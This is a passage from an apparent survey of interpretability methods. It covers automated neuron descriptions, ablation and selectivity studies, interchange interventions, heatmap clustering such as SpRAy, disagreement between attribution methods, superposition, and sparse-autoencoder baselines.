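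For GPT-2 XL neurons, the best of the five descriptions averaged 0.85, against 0.64 for the single descriptions of Bills and colleagues. But having five attempts is itself an advantage, because when the researchers gave each neuron descriptions of other neurons, the best still averaged 0.65, about the same as the older method's real descriptions. The substantial gap between 0.85 and 0.65 is therefore a fairer measure of what the new descriptions add. The average over all five new descriptions was only 0.65. On Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model from Meta, the best averaged 0.71 and the average over all five was 0.52, barely above chance.

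The scores also don't show whether the five descriptions together cover everything the neuron responds to. They come from a version of AUC that fails the missing-labels test, so a description that covers only one of five meanings can get a perfect score.

In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) let the number of descriptions per neuron vary and improve each description by trial and error. A language model drafts a broad description, splits it into single conditions and groups the similar ones. For each group, it then proposes eight new wordings per round for up to five rounds, keeping whichever best predicts the neuron's activity. The researchers tested 200 frequently active neurons in each of four layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. The neurons received between two and six descriptions on average, and the correlation between predicted and real activity ranged from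 0.39 to 0.66, depending on the model and layer.

The rewording raised the correlation by about 0.05 to 0.10, a gain that may partly reflect picking the best of some 40 candidates. Liu and colleagues measured this gain only against their own method without the rewording. They compare their method with another group's single descriptions by printing both side by side. In one example, the single description of a Llama neuron is particular American towns, mostly ones with universities. The new method gives three descriptions of the same neuron: the name "Rolla", towns known for a notable institution, and any populated place in the world. The third includes the other two, so they seem to be guesses at how broad one meaning is rather than three separate meanings.

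Another way to avoid depending on top examples is to start from the neuron's weights. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) splits these weights into several components, describes each one, and checks whether texts that show the described concept activate the neuron more than neutral texts do. The component descriptions scored from 0.46 to 0.71 on this test, higher than descriptions built from sparse autoencoder features. Removing a neuron's top component brought the neuron's activation close to zero, while removing other components hardly changed it, which top examples alone could not have shown.

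All these tests check only whether a description matches when a neuron is active. When Huang and colleagues altered the activity of well-described neurons, they found little or no effect on the behaviour the descriptions implied.

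## Removing and altering single neurons

A neuron can carry information that the network never uses. Suppose a neuron is active on every year mentioned in a text and on nothing else, but the next layer multiplies its activation by zero. "Years" is then a perfect description of what activates the neuron, but removing the neuron would not change the network's output. To find out whether a network uses a neuron, researchers change the neuron's activation and check whether the output changes.

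A neuron's activation alone poorly predicts the effect of removing it. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) measured the effect of removing each of the 256 filters in a small network that judges whether a text is positive or negative, using 100 inputs. This effect had a correlation of only 0.19 with the filter's activation, but 0.99 with the activation multiplied by its gradient. The paper calls the second figure somewhat artificial. Like gradient times input, this product estimates the effect of setting the value to zero, so a close match is unsurprising.

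### Switching a unit off

The simplest intervention is ablation. Researchers measure the network's accuracy on a test set, then measure it again with one unit's activation held at a fixed value for every input. The drop in accuracy shows how much the network depended on that unit.

The unit's activation is usually fixed at zero, which can be an unusual value for it. If the activation normally lies between 5 and 6, the later layers never received a zero from that unit in training, and they may fail for that reason alone. Painting half a photograph grey in a deletion test causes the same problem.

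Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that setting units to their average activations did more damage than setting them to zero. This is likely because many ReLU units output zero on most inputs, so their average can be a value they never take. For example, a unit that outputs 10 on one input in ten and 0 on the rest has an average of 1.

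### Do class-selective units matter more?

Morcos and colleagues wanted to know whether the units that are easiest to describe are also the most important. They measured how strongly each unit prefers one class:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average over all other classes. A unit active for only one class scores 1, and a unit equally active for every class scores 0.

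Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time from a small MNIST network, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. In the MNIST network, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. They concluded that studying highly selective units, or the images that best activate a unit, may be a misleading way to understand a network.

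They also found that networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than others as more units were removed. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled images, the five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. Networks that generalize better therefore seem to depend less on single units.

These results concern selectivity for classes, and Morcos and colleagues say the results might not hold for simpler features. According to a summary by Leavitt and Morcos, Ukita found that removing units selective for one such feature, edge orientation, harmed accuracy more than removing less selective units.

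Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, objected that overall accuracy hides most of the damage from removing a unit. They trained AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier, to recognise 365 kinds of place. One unit in its last convolutional layer responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Those two losses lower the average over 365 classes by about 0.1 points. For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

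The largest of 365 per-class changes will usually look impressive, even if the changes are mostly noise. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this well by also removing random directions, which hurt the worst-hit class less than removing a single unit did. The classifier's units therefore differed from random directions, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues found no such difference when they compared the top examples for BERT's neurons with those for random directions.

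A unit's selectivity is still a poor predictor of how much damage its removal will do. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review, reports a correlation of about 0.22 in magnitude between selectivity and the largest drop for any class, and notes that many highly selective units were unimportant. A unit's preferred concepts are more useful for predicting which class will suffer. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each unit's overlap with 1,198 labelled concepts, the measure used in Network Dissection. For units from two new networks, it correctly predicted the worst-hit class 39 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.3 per cent for a random guess among 365 classes.

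How much a network depends on single units also varies with how it was trained. Zhou and colleagues used dropout, randomly switching off half the channels in the last convolutional layer during training. Removing any one channel from that layer afterward reduced accuracy on particular classes much less than it did in a network trained without dropout.

### Backups, combinations and compensation

Removing one neuron may change nothing because another neuron supplies the same signal. Suppose neurons $a$ and $b$ both equal 1 when an image contains a dog and 0 otherwise, and the output is $\max(a, b)$. Removing either neuron alone leaves the output unchanged, so testing them one at a time would suggest that the network uses neither. But removing both makes the output 0 for every image.

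Later layers can also compensate for a missing neuron. Suppose a neuron computes $a = s$ for some signal $s \ge 0$, a later neuron computes $b = \mathrm{ReLU}(s - a)$, and the output is $a + b$. Normally $b$ is 0 on every input, so $a$ supplies the whole output. But if we set $a$ to zero, $b$ becomes $s$ and the output doesn't change. We would have to hold $b$ at 0 while removing $a$ to see what $a$ normally does, and the output would then fall to 0.

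Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, give an example of the opposite problem. Two neurons are each on or off, and the class is 1 if exactly one of them is on. If all four combinations are equally common, neither neuron alone carries any information about the class, so both would look irrelevant in a search for informative units, even though removing either one reduces the network to guessing.

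Because of such backups, Amjad and colleagues removed many neurons in sequence instead of just one. They used small fully connected networks, trained 35 or 50 times from different random starting weights. They ranked the neurons by selectivity and by mutual information with the class.

When all the neurons in a network were ranked together, removing the least informative ones first did more harm than removing neurons at random, which agrees with the results of Morcos and colleagues. When each layer was ranked separately, the informative neurons usually mattered more.

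The two results are compatible because layers differ. Suppose two neurons in the first layer have information scores of 0.1 and 0.2, and removing each one separately lowers accuracy by 4 and 6 points, respectively. Two neurons in the second layer have scores of 0.6 and 0.7, and removing each one lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. Within each layer, the more informative neuron matters more, but across all four neurons the rank correlation is −0.6. In the real networks, individual first-layer neurons carried little information about the class, but all the later layers depended on them. Neurons in the later layers were more informative, but other neurons could often make up for their loss. In one layer of 500 neurons, Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of the most informative before the network could no longer classify images, although 100 of those were enough for full accuracy.

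This can't fully explain the conflict between Amjad and colleagues' results and those of Morcos and colleagues, although Amjad and colleagues believe it does. Morcos and colleagues had also looked at each layer of their convolutional networks separately. On CIFAR-10, the negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. The difference may lie in the networks, since the convolutional ones used batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. Amjad and colleagues' results were less clear for networks trained with batch normalisation.

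Removing several neurons together can have effects that cannot be predicted from removing them one at a time. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that removing a pair of neurons from a small digit classifier often did more damage than the two separate removals added together. It also reports that removing 10 or 25 per cent of the filters in some layers of VGG-19 made the network better at recognising certain classes.

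### Training networks to avoid selective units

Ablation measures how a finished network copes with the loss of a unit, not whether the network needed to develop such a unit in the first place. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, added the average selectivity of all units, $\mu_{SI}$, to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_c y_c \log \hat{y}_c - \alpha\, \mu_{SI}$$

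The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat{y}_c$ is the predicted probability. A negative $\alpha$ penalizes selectivity, and a positive $\alpha$ rewards it.

Setting $\alpha = -1$ lowered the average selectivity of a ResNet-18 trained on a reduced version of ImageNet from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised its accuracy from 51.57 to 53.60 per cent. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity to about a twentieth of its normal level lowered accuracy by only about 2 points. Even a small reward for selectivity lowered accuracy, and at $\alpha = 5$ the ResNet-18's accuracy dropped to about 25 per cent.

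The penalty could have spread each selective signal over several units instead of removing it. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the weighted combinations of units with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty had not simply spread the signals out. The exceptions were the last two convolutional layers, where the maximum hardly changed. This is unsurprising, because the output layer has to produce a separate score for each class from what these layers supply.

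The experiment shows that image classifiers can work well with few class-selective units, but an ordinary classifier may still use the selective units it has. Retraining produces a different network, as in ROAR, so explaining an existing network still requires intervening on that network.

### The sentiment neuron

Studies of language models disagree in similar ways. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, studied translation and language models built from LSTMs, the standard design for text before transformers. They trained a simple classifier to predict a property of each word, such as its part of speech, from the model's activations. They counted neurons with large weights in the classifier as important for that property. According to Amjad and colleagues, removing these neurons harmed predictions of parts of speech and meanings more than removing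 the same number of unimportant ones.

But this part of the evidence shows only that the neurons carry the information, because the damage was to the added classifier, which is not part of the language model and had also supplied the ranking. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) has the same limitation. It found that removing a direction associated with positive and negative feeling from three language models made sentiment harder to read from their activations, while removing random directions did not. It read the sentiment with a separately trained classifier, so the result doesn't establish that the models themselves use the direction.

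Dalvi and colleagues also switched off neurons in the translation and language models themselves, which does test whether the models use those neurons. For this they ranked neurons by how closely their activity matched that of some neuron in a separately trained copy of the model, and they report that their ablation experiments supported their rankings. But this ranking ignores what a neuron responds to, so it can't show that a neuron matters because it responds to verbs, for example.

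The best-known selective neuron in a language model is the "sentiment neuron", which Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever described in 2017. They had trained an LSTM only to predict text, and one of its neurons tracked whether a review was positive or negative. Donnelly and Roegiest removed this neuron in a 2019 study. Leavitt and Morcos call the effects on performance "equivocal" in *Selectivity considered harmful*, but in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) they describe the same study more strongly, as finding minimal impact on the network's ability to detect sentiment. On either reading, the neuron was a good indicator of sentiment, but the network could largely work without it.

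A likely explanation is that other neurons also carry sentiment. One can test this by removing a direction that combines many neurons. If $h$ is the list of activations and $v$ is a direction of length 1, the altered activations are

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\, v$$

If $v$ has a single non-zero entry, this is the same as setting one neuron to zero. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) applied it to Pythia-2.8b, a transformer language model, as it labelled film reviews positive or negative. Removing a sentiment direction from every token at every layer reduced the gap between the scores of the two answers by 71 per cent and lowered accuracy to 62 per cent. This made the model's own answers worse, so the model does use the direction. The comparison with the sentiment neuron is only suggestive, since the two networks differ greatly and the direction was removed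 at every layer.

### Giving a neuron its value from another input

An interchange intervention makes a more specific test than ablation, because it predicts what the new output should be. Huang and colleagues illustrate it with the prompt "The year after Y is", which a model must complete with the next year. Suppose the description of a neuron $a$ is "years". The test proceeds as follows:

1. Run the model on a source prompt, "The year after 2000 is", and record the neuron's activation, $z$.
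2. Run the model on a base prompt, "The year after 2023 is", but set the neuron to $z$ and leave everything else to compute as usual.
3. Compare the answer with 2001, the correct answer to the source prompt.

If the neuron tells the rest of the model which year it has read, the model should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron doesn't determine the year in this task. Writing $M$ for the model, $b$ for the base prompt and $s$ for the source prompt, the description passes if

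$$M_{a \leftarrow z}(b) = M(s)$$

for every pair of prompts. The value $z$ is one that the neuron really takes, which avoids the main objection to setting it to zero. But the model may still never have met that value in combination with the activations of its other neurons on the base prompt.

Huang and colleagues applied this test to the descriptions that Bills and colleagues produced for GPT-2 XL. They chose common concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations, and for each concept wrote two tasks that GPT-2 XL could already solve, such as naming the capital of a country or changing a verb to the past tense. For each task, they made 256 pairs of prompts and exchanged the activations of groups of neurons, starting with those whose descriptions matched the concept with the highest scores.

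On most tasks, exchanging the described neurons changed the answer about as often as exchanging random ones. Only the neurons described as responding to numbers did better than random. Neurons chosen because their activity closely followed the concept in the test prompts did far better than both the described and the random neurons. This method had the advantage of using the test prompts, but its success shows that neurons with an effect existed and the descriptions mostly failed to identify them.

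The groups of neurons that had an effect were large. In the first layer of GPT-2 XL, the best fifth of the neurons, about 1,300, accounted for 80 per cent of the effect. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way.

This is a demanding standard for a single neuron. Suppose ten neurons all register whether a verb is in the past tense, and the next layer follows the majority. Exchanging one of them would never change the answer, even though the network uses all ten. GPT-2 XL may therefore still use the described neurons, but the results show that choosing which neurons to edit from their descriptions would barely help someone change how the model handles verbs.

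### Small groups of neurons

Some interventions on small groups of units have had clearer effects. Leavitt and Morcos praise a 2019 study in which Bau and colleagues found sets of units in image generators that control whether windows or people appear in the picture. Changing the window units adds or removes windows, so their activity does more than correlate with windows in the picture.

*Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) reports that a few neurons per layer have most of the effect on how recent language models represent an emotion. It ranked the neurons in each layer for each emotion and set the highest-ranked ones to zero. To measure the effect, it projected the model's internal state at the last token onto a direction for the emotion and summed the values over all layers. This score fell sharply with the top two neurons in every layer zeroed, and again with the top four. Zeroing as many as 128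 per layer had little further effect.

This is better evidence for neurons than the GPT-2 XL results, but the score measures a representation inside the model, and lowering it may not make the model's text less emotional. Two neurons per layer are also a sizeable group, 60 in a model with 30 layers. The levelling off after four doesn't show that the remaining neurons are irrelevant to the emotion, because some may duplicate one another or affect the text without changing the score.

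Leavitt and Morcos propose an experiment to compare single neurons with combinations of neurons. Researchers would first remove single neurons that respond to a feature such as curves and measure how much accuracy on round objects drops. If the network relies on those neurons, removing more selective ones should reduce accuracy more. The researchers would then remove the combination of neurons that best represents curves in the same network. A much larger drop in accuracy would mean that the network relies mainly on the combination, and that describing its neurons one by one would miss most of how it recognises curves.

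## Combining local explanations into an account of the whole network

An engineer might have a faithful attribution map for every input, or a correct description of every neuron, and still not know how the whole network works. The contribution of one input feature or neuron often depends on the others, so combining local explanations that are each true can produce a false account of the network.

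### Averages that hide interactions

Many staircases have a light with a switch at each end, and flipping either switch turns the light on or off. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the positions of the switches, each 1 or −1, the product $x_1 x_2$ describes the light, with 1 for on and −1 for off. The table compares the product with the sum $x_1 + x_2$:

| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Product | Gradient of the product | Sum | Gradient of the sum |
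|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) | 2 | (1, 1) |
| (1, −1) | −1 | (−1, 1) | 0 | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | (1, −1) | 0 | (1, 1) |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | (−1, −1) | −2 | (1, 1) |
| Average | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 1) |
| Average absolute value | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) |

The average gradient of the product is zero for both switches, even though together they completely determine the light. Taking absolute values before averaging gives 1 for each switch, but it also gives 1 for each input of the sum, where the inputs don't interact at all.

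The four separate gradients distinguish the functions if each is paired with its input. The gradient of the product with respect to $x_1$ always equals $x_2$, but averaging the gradients loses this pattern.

Global summaries of Shapley scores have the same problem. SHAP users often rank features by their average absolute score over a dataset. Suppose an absent switch is equally likely to be in either position. Knowing only one switch then leaves the expected output at zero, so each switch's score is half the output, $x_1x_2/2$. For the function $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, the scores are $x_1/2$ and $x_2/2$. All four scores have absolute value 1/2, so both functions get the same summary.

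Plotting the individual scores preserves more information. When $x_1 = 1$, its score is always 1/2 for the half-sum, but can be either 1/2 or −1/2 for the product. This spread shows that $x_1$ interacts with some other feature, but not which one. With 20 features there are only 190 pairs to check, while an image with 150,000 colour values has about 11 billion.

### Sorting heatmaps into groups

Averaging heatmaps is even less informative for photographs, because the same pixel shows different things in different pictures. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) gives the example of a network that recognises one ship by its sails, another by its bow and a third by its wheelhouse. The average of the heatmaps highlights only the centre of the image.

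Their method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), sorts heatmaps into groups instead of averaging them. It computes a layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) map for every image, shrinks the maps to a common size and measures how similar they are. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe one way to do this. The similarity of maps $h_i$ and $h_j$ is

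$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\|h_i - h_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ sets how close two maps must be to count as similar. These values form a matrix $S$, and the method computes the eigenvalues of $L = I - D^{-1}S$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix that holds the row sums of $S$. The number of eigenvalues close to zero indicates the number of well-separated groups. For example, if four maps form two identical pairs with no similarity between the pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 1 and 1. If all four maps are identical, they are 0, 1, 1 and 1. A large jump after the second eigenvalue therefore suggests two groups, which a person can then inspect.

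Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC 2007, which has 9,963 images. The classifier was an older design, not a deep network, and used Fisher vectors, which summarise the statistics of small image patches. The heatmaps fell into four groups. In one, the classifier had used the horse and rider, and in another, the hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping. In the other two, it had used a copyright tag near the bottom of the image, and these groups differed only in whether the photograph was portrait or landscape. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, which had gone unnoticed for almost a decade.

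They then removed the tag from a horse photograph, and the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the picture "horse". Removing the tag hardly changed the output of a deep network trained for the same task. The two models had nearly the same average precision on horses, 80.5 and 81.6 per cent, so their test scores did not reveal this difference.

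These edits make the finding convincing even to someone who distrusts LRP. Clustering contributed less to it, because Lapuschkin and colleagues had already noticed the tag on individual heatmaps. Even averaging the heatmaps would have helped, since this classifier's average horse heatmap was brightest around where the tag usually appeared.

Their better evidence for clustering comes from the deep network. The network needed square inputs, so they filled the space around each photograph by repeating its border pixels, which usually gave aeroplane images a plain blue margin. They had looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing anything odd, but with SpRAy they found a group of aeroplane images that the network recognised partly by this margin. Changing how they filled the space strongly affected the network's output.

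The horse tag was easy to find for several reasons. It was small, either present or absent, and nearly always in the same part of the image, so the heatmaps that highlighted it looked alike. It appeared in enough photographs to form a group, but not in all of them, so the group stood apart. A person could also recognise it at a glance and edit it out. A slight blur throughout every image would have none of these properties, so a model's reliance on it would be harder to find.

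Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy under harder conditions, with sets of 1,000 images in which as few as ten broke the link between a planted cue and the class. SpRAy worked well when the cue was a bright or dark background behind a coloured square. When the cue for smiling in a set of faces was how bold a watermark looked, SpRAy put 30 unsmiling faces in the group with a bold watermark, but only six belonged there. When the cue for blond hair was the person's gender, SpRAy produced no usable groups. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender had to draw the groups by hand on plots of the data.

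Some of SpRAy's groups followed features that nobody had planted, such as the background colour behind the faces or a black bar across some medical images. Delzer and Bender reasonably count these as failures, because they needed correct labels for the planted cue. But the black bar appeared only in images of one class, and an auditor searching for unknown faults might want to know about it. The test shows that SpRAy is unreliable at finding a particular cue, but gives less evidence about how often it finds something worth investigating.

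An extension in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) scores each class by how clearly its heatmaps separate into groups, so that users know which classes to inspect first. A high score doesn't prove there is a fault, because a network that recognises some ships by their sails and others by their bows might also get one.

### When methods disagree about one prediction

A summary of many maps also inherits the choices of the method that produced them. Lapuschkin and colleagues trained six networks to play the video game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall, so that the ball gets behind it and keeps scoring. To track what the networks had learned, they divided the relevance on each object by the object's share of the screen:

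$$r = \frac{\text{relevance on object}}{\text{total relevance}} \times \frac{\text{area of screen}}{\text{area of object}}$$

Grouping pixels into objects avoids the problem with averaged ship photographs, because the score is for the ball, wherever it is on the screen. With LRP, the ball became important first, then the paddle, and later the tunnel, at about the time the networks began to dig tunnels. With gradients, the tunnel never became important. Lapuschkin and colleagues count this in favour of LRP. The LRP result fits the networks' behaviour, but a more direct test would be to fill in the tunnel on the screen and see whether the networks choose a different move.

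Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists about conflicts between explanation methods. Twenty-two of the data scientists almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They mostly ignored the size of the scores, which they considered incomparable between methods. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether their scores were positive or negative.

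Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement counts only the shared features that have the same rank in both. If one explanation ranks salary, debt and age in that order and another ranks debt, salary and age, feature agreement is 1 but rank agreement is only 1/3.

One study compared six methods: the gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP. On a network that predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. The gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed well with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs agreed poorly with each other. This matches the account by Han and colleagues, in which the gradient and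 SmoothGrad add noise to the input, while gradient times input and Integrated Gradients scale it towards zero.

The agreement scores between explanation methods need a comparison with chance. The data on defendants had only seven features, and feature agreement used the top five. Two random rankings would share 5/7 of their top five on average, or about 0.71, and could never share less than 3/5. A score of 0.7 would therefore be no better than chance. On news articles, the top 11 words made up about a quarter of an average text, so chance agreement was only about 0.25. The gradient and gradient times input had a feature agreement of 0.61 on these articles, a much better result than 0.7 would be on the defendant data. But for most pairs of methods, rank agreement on the news articles was below 0.1.

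Agreement between attribution methods also depends on the size of the features they score. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on images when they scored whole regions, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored individual pixels. Ranking a few regions is easier than ranking thousands of pixels. The near-zero correlation also doesn't prove that Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad highlighted different objects, because two maps can mark the same bird and still differ in the signs they give its pixels.

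One data scientist described a loan refusal in which one explanation gave bankruptcy a positive score and another gave it a negative one. Both explanations could be right, although the data scientist thought the model deserved trust only if the first one was right. For example, the function $g$ from Bilodeau and colleagues has a negative gradient at $x = 2$, but every complete method gives a positive score there. Sarpong and Commey argue that the question of which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, because the methods rest on different assumptions.

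People who use these methods rarely settle conflicts this way. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to 24 or 25 researchers and engineers (the paper gives both numbers). In 86 per cent of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. This might make the models simpler and easier to explain, since the methods would agree more if a model were closer to linear around each input. But it doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing model, and two methods can give the same score even when neither measures what the user wants to know.

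### More features than neurons

Explaining a network by describing its neurons requires good descriptions of enough of them. Bills and colleagues described the neurons of GPT-2 XL, but only about 1,700 of their descriptions, or 0.6 per cent, scored at least 0.8. An account based on these would omit almost all of the model's neurons, and those it included would not be a fair sample, because they would be the easiest to put into words.

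Describing more neurons might not be enough to explain a whole network. When Huang and colleagues pooled neurons with similar descriptions, their advantage in F1 score over random neurons shrank from 0.31 with one neuron to 0.04 with 16. They infer that the described neurons had already supplied most of the relevant information. But 16 random neurons did nearly as well, which also suggests that traces of a concept are spread over much of the layer.

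*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation for why features are spread across neurons. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that involves several neurons.

Three features, A, B and C, can share two neurons if their directions are 120 degrees apart. One such arrangement gives these activations:

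| Active feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| B | −0.97 | 0.26 |
| C | 0.26 | −0.97 |
| A and B | −0.26 | 0.97 |

A value of 0.26 on neuron 1 could mean that C is fully active or that A is active at 37 per cent of full strength. If only one feature is active at a time, A produces the highest value on both neurons. Someone who looked at the top examples would label both neurons "A" and miss B and C.

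The next layer can still tell the features apart by using both neurons. To measure a feature, it multiplies the two activations by the two numbers in that feature's row and adds the results. When only A is active, this gives 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. A ReLU then turns the negative values into zero, which leaves exactly the right answer. (In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, the ReLU comes only at this stage, so the shared activations can be negative.)

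The scheme fails when several features are active together. If A and B are both active, each has a measured value of only 0.5, and if all three are active, they cancel out. This rarely matters if the features are rare. If each is active independently on 1 per cent of inputs, two or more are active together on only about 0.03 per cent.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data and found that they do adopt such arrangements. With five features and two dimensions, a network kept only the two most important features when all five were usually active. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a pentagon. The networks also formed triangles like the one above. In later toy models, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that more frequent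 features tend to be better represented, so a list of what such a network represents may omit rare features.

Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of their toy-model findings on superposition carries over to real networks. Superposition would explain why so many neurons respond to unrelated things, but the existence of such neurons doesn't prove that superposition is the cause. If superposition is common, the natural parts to describe are directions in activation space rather than neurons, and sparse autoencoders are one attempt to find those directions.

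Finding the right directions would still not explain how the network combines them. For example, we could describe two features perfectly and still not know whether the next layer adds or multiplies them.

### From appealing examples to testable hypotheses

Leavitt and Morcos argue that interpretability research relies too much on examples that feel convincing. A striking picture of what activates a neuron encourages people to assume that the picture is typical of the neuron's behaviour, that the neuron is responsible for a distinct part of the task, and that it behaves like the rest of the network. Researchers need to test each assumption separately.

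An example from Huszár shows that the image a neuron responds to most strongly can be untypical of the images it detects. In the example, a neuron detects random noise by measuring how probable an image is under a Gaussian distribution. The most probable image is plain grey, because grey is the average value of every pixel. But almost every image drawn from that distribution looks like the static on an untuned television. An optimiser searching for the image that most activates the neuron would therefore return a grey square instead of static.

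To show what they want instead, they improve one hypothesis in four steps, the last of which leads to their proposed experiment on neurons that respond to curves:

| Strength | Hypothesis | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Neurons selective for features are the foundation of how networks function | "Foundation" is too vague for any result to refute it |
| Weak | If selectivity is important, networks should contain selective neurons | Testable, but selective neurons could exist by chance or go unused |
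| Average | If the best accuracy requires selective neurons, removing them should lower accuracy | Tests cause and effect, but offers no rival explanation |
| Strong | Removing curve-selective neurons should harm accuracy on round objects in proportion to their selectivity, but removing a combination should do more harm if the network relies more on combinations | Predicts where the damage will occur and how large it will be, and compares two explanations |

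A description based on a neuron's top examples supports only the weak hypothesis, that a selective neuron exists. Ablation studies test the average hypothesis, although backup neurons can hide the effect of removing a neuron that the network uses. The work on the horse tag nearly meets the standard for the strong hypothesis. Lapuschkin and colleagues used heatmaps to form a specific claim about the tag, tested it by removing the tag from photographs and adding it to others, and had a second model for comparison.

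Other researchers see local findings as a sound place to start. Olah and colleagues, whom Leavitt and Morcos cite, propose selective neurons as building blocks for understanding networks. Elhage and colleagues justify working with parts on the grounds that nobody can hold a whole network in mind at once. They also point to unusually detailed studies of a few neurons, such as curve detectors, and to reports of similar neurons in different networks. If the same curve detectors appear in many image models, a thorough study of one in a single model could apply to the others.

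The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Leavitt and Morcos call intuition "an indispensable first step", and Huang and colleagues think automated descriptions can help people explore hypotheses if they know the error rates. Leavitt and Morcos, like Elhage and colleagues, also want more attention to directions that combine several neurons. The two sides still disagree about whether single neurons are a good first place to look. The case for single neurons is stronger in image models, where some match recognisable features, than in large language models, where Elhage and colleagues say such neurons seem to be rare.

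## Comparing learned features with random baselines

Researchers turned from neurons to sparse autoencoders because superposition would leave many features without a neuron of their own. By 2024, they had trained autoencoders on models as large as Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. The autoencoders' features are often easier to describe than neurons, but this is weak evidence that they reflect what the network learned if features that don't depend on its training are just as easy to describe.

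### What a sparse autoencoder learns

A sparse autoencoder takes the list of activations $x$ from one layer of a network and computes

$$z = \sigma(W^{\text{enc}} x + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{\text{dec}} z + b^{\text{dec}}$$

The first step, the encoder, determines how active each feature is. The function $\sigma$ sets most of the entries of $z$ to zero. The second step, the decoder, rebuilds the activations by adding up one direction per feature, each multiplied by that feature's activation. The directions are the columns of $W^{\text{dec}}$. Training adjusts both steps to minimise

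$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\, \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 \right]$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and the second penalises feature activations so that few features are active at a time. TopK, a common variant, drops the second term and keeps only the $k$ largest activations.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues rewrote the 2,304 activations at one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a 2024 Google language model, using 73,728 features, of which about 160 were active at a time. Neither term of the autoencoder's loss measures whether the rest of the network uses these features. Nobody has a list of the network's true features to compare them with, so researchers rely on indirect scores.

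### Features of networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the idea of the parameter randomisation test to these scores. They used Pythia language models from 2023, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on several versions of each model. One version was the ordinary trained model. In two others, they replaced the trained weights with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. One of these kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input, and the other replaced them too. A fourth version was the model before training.

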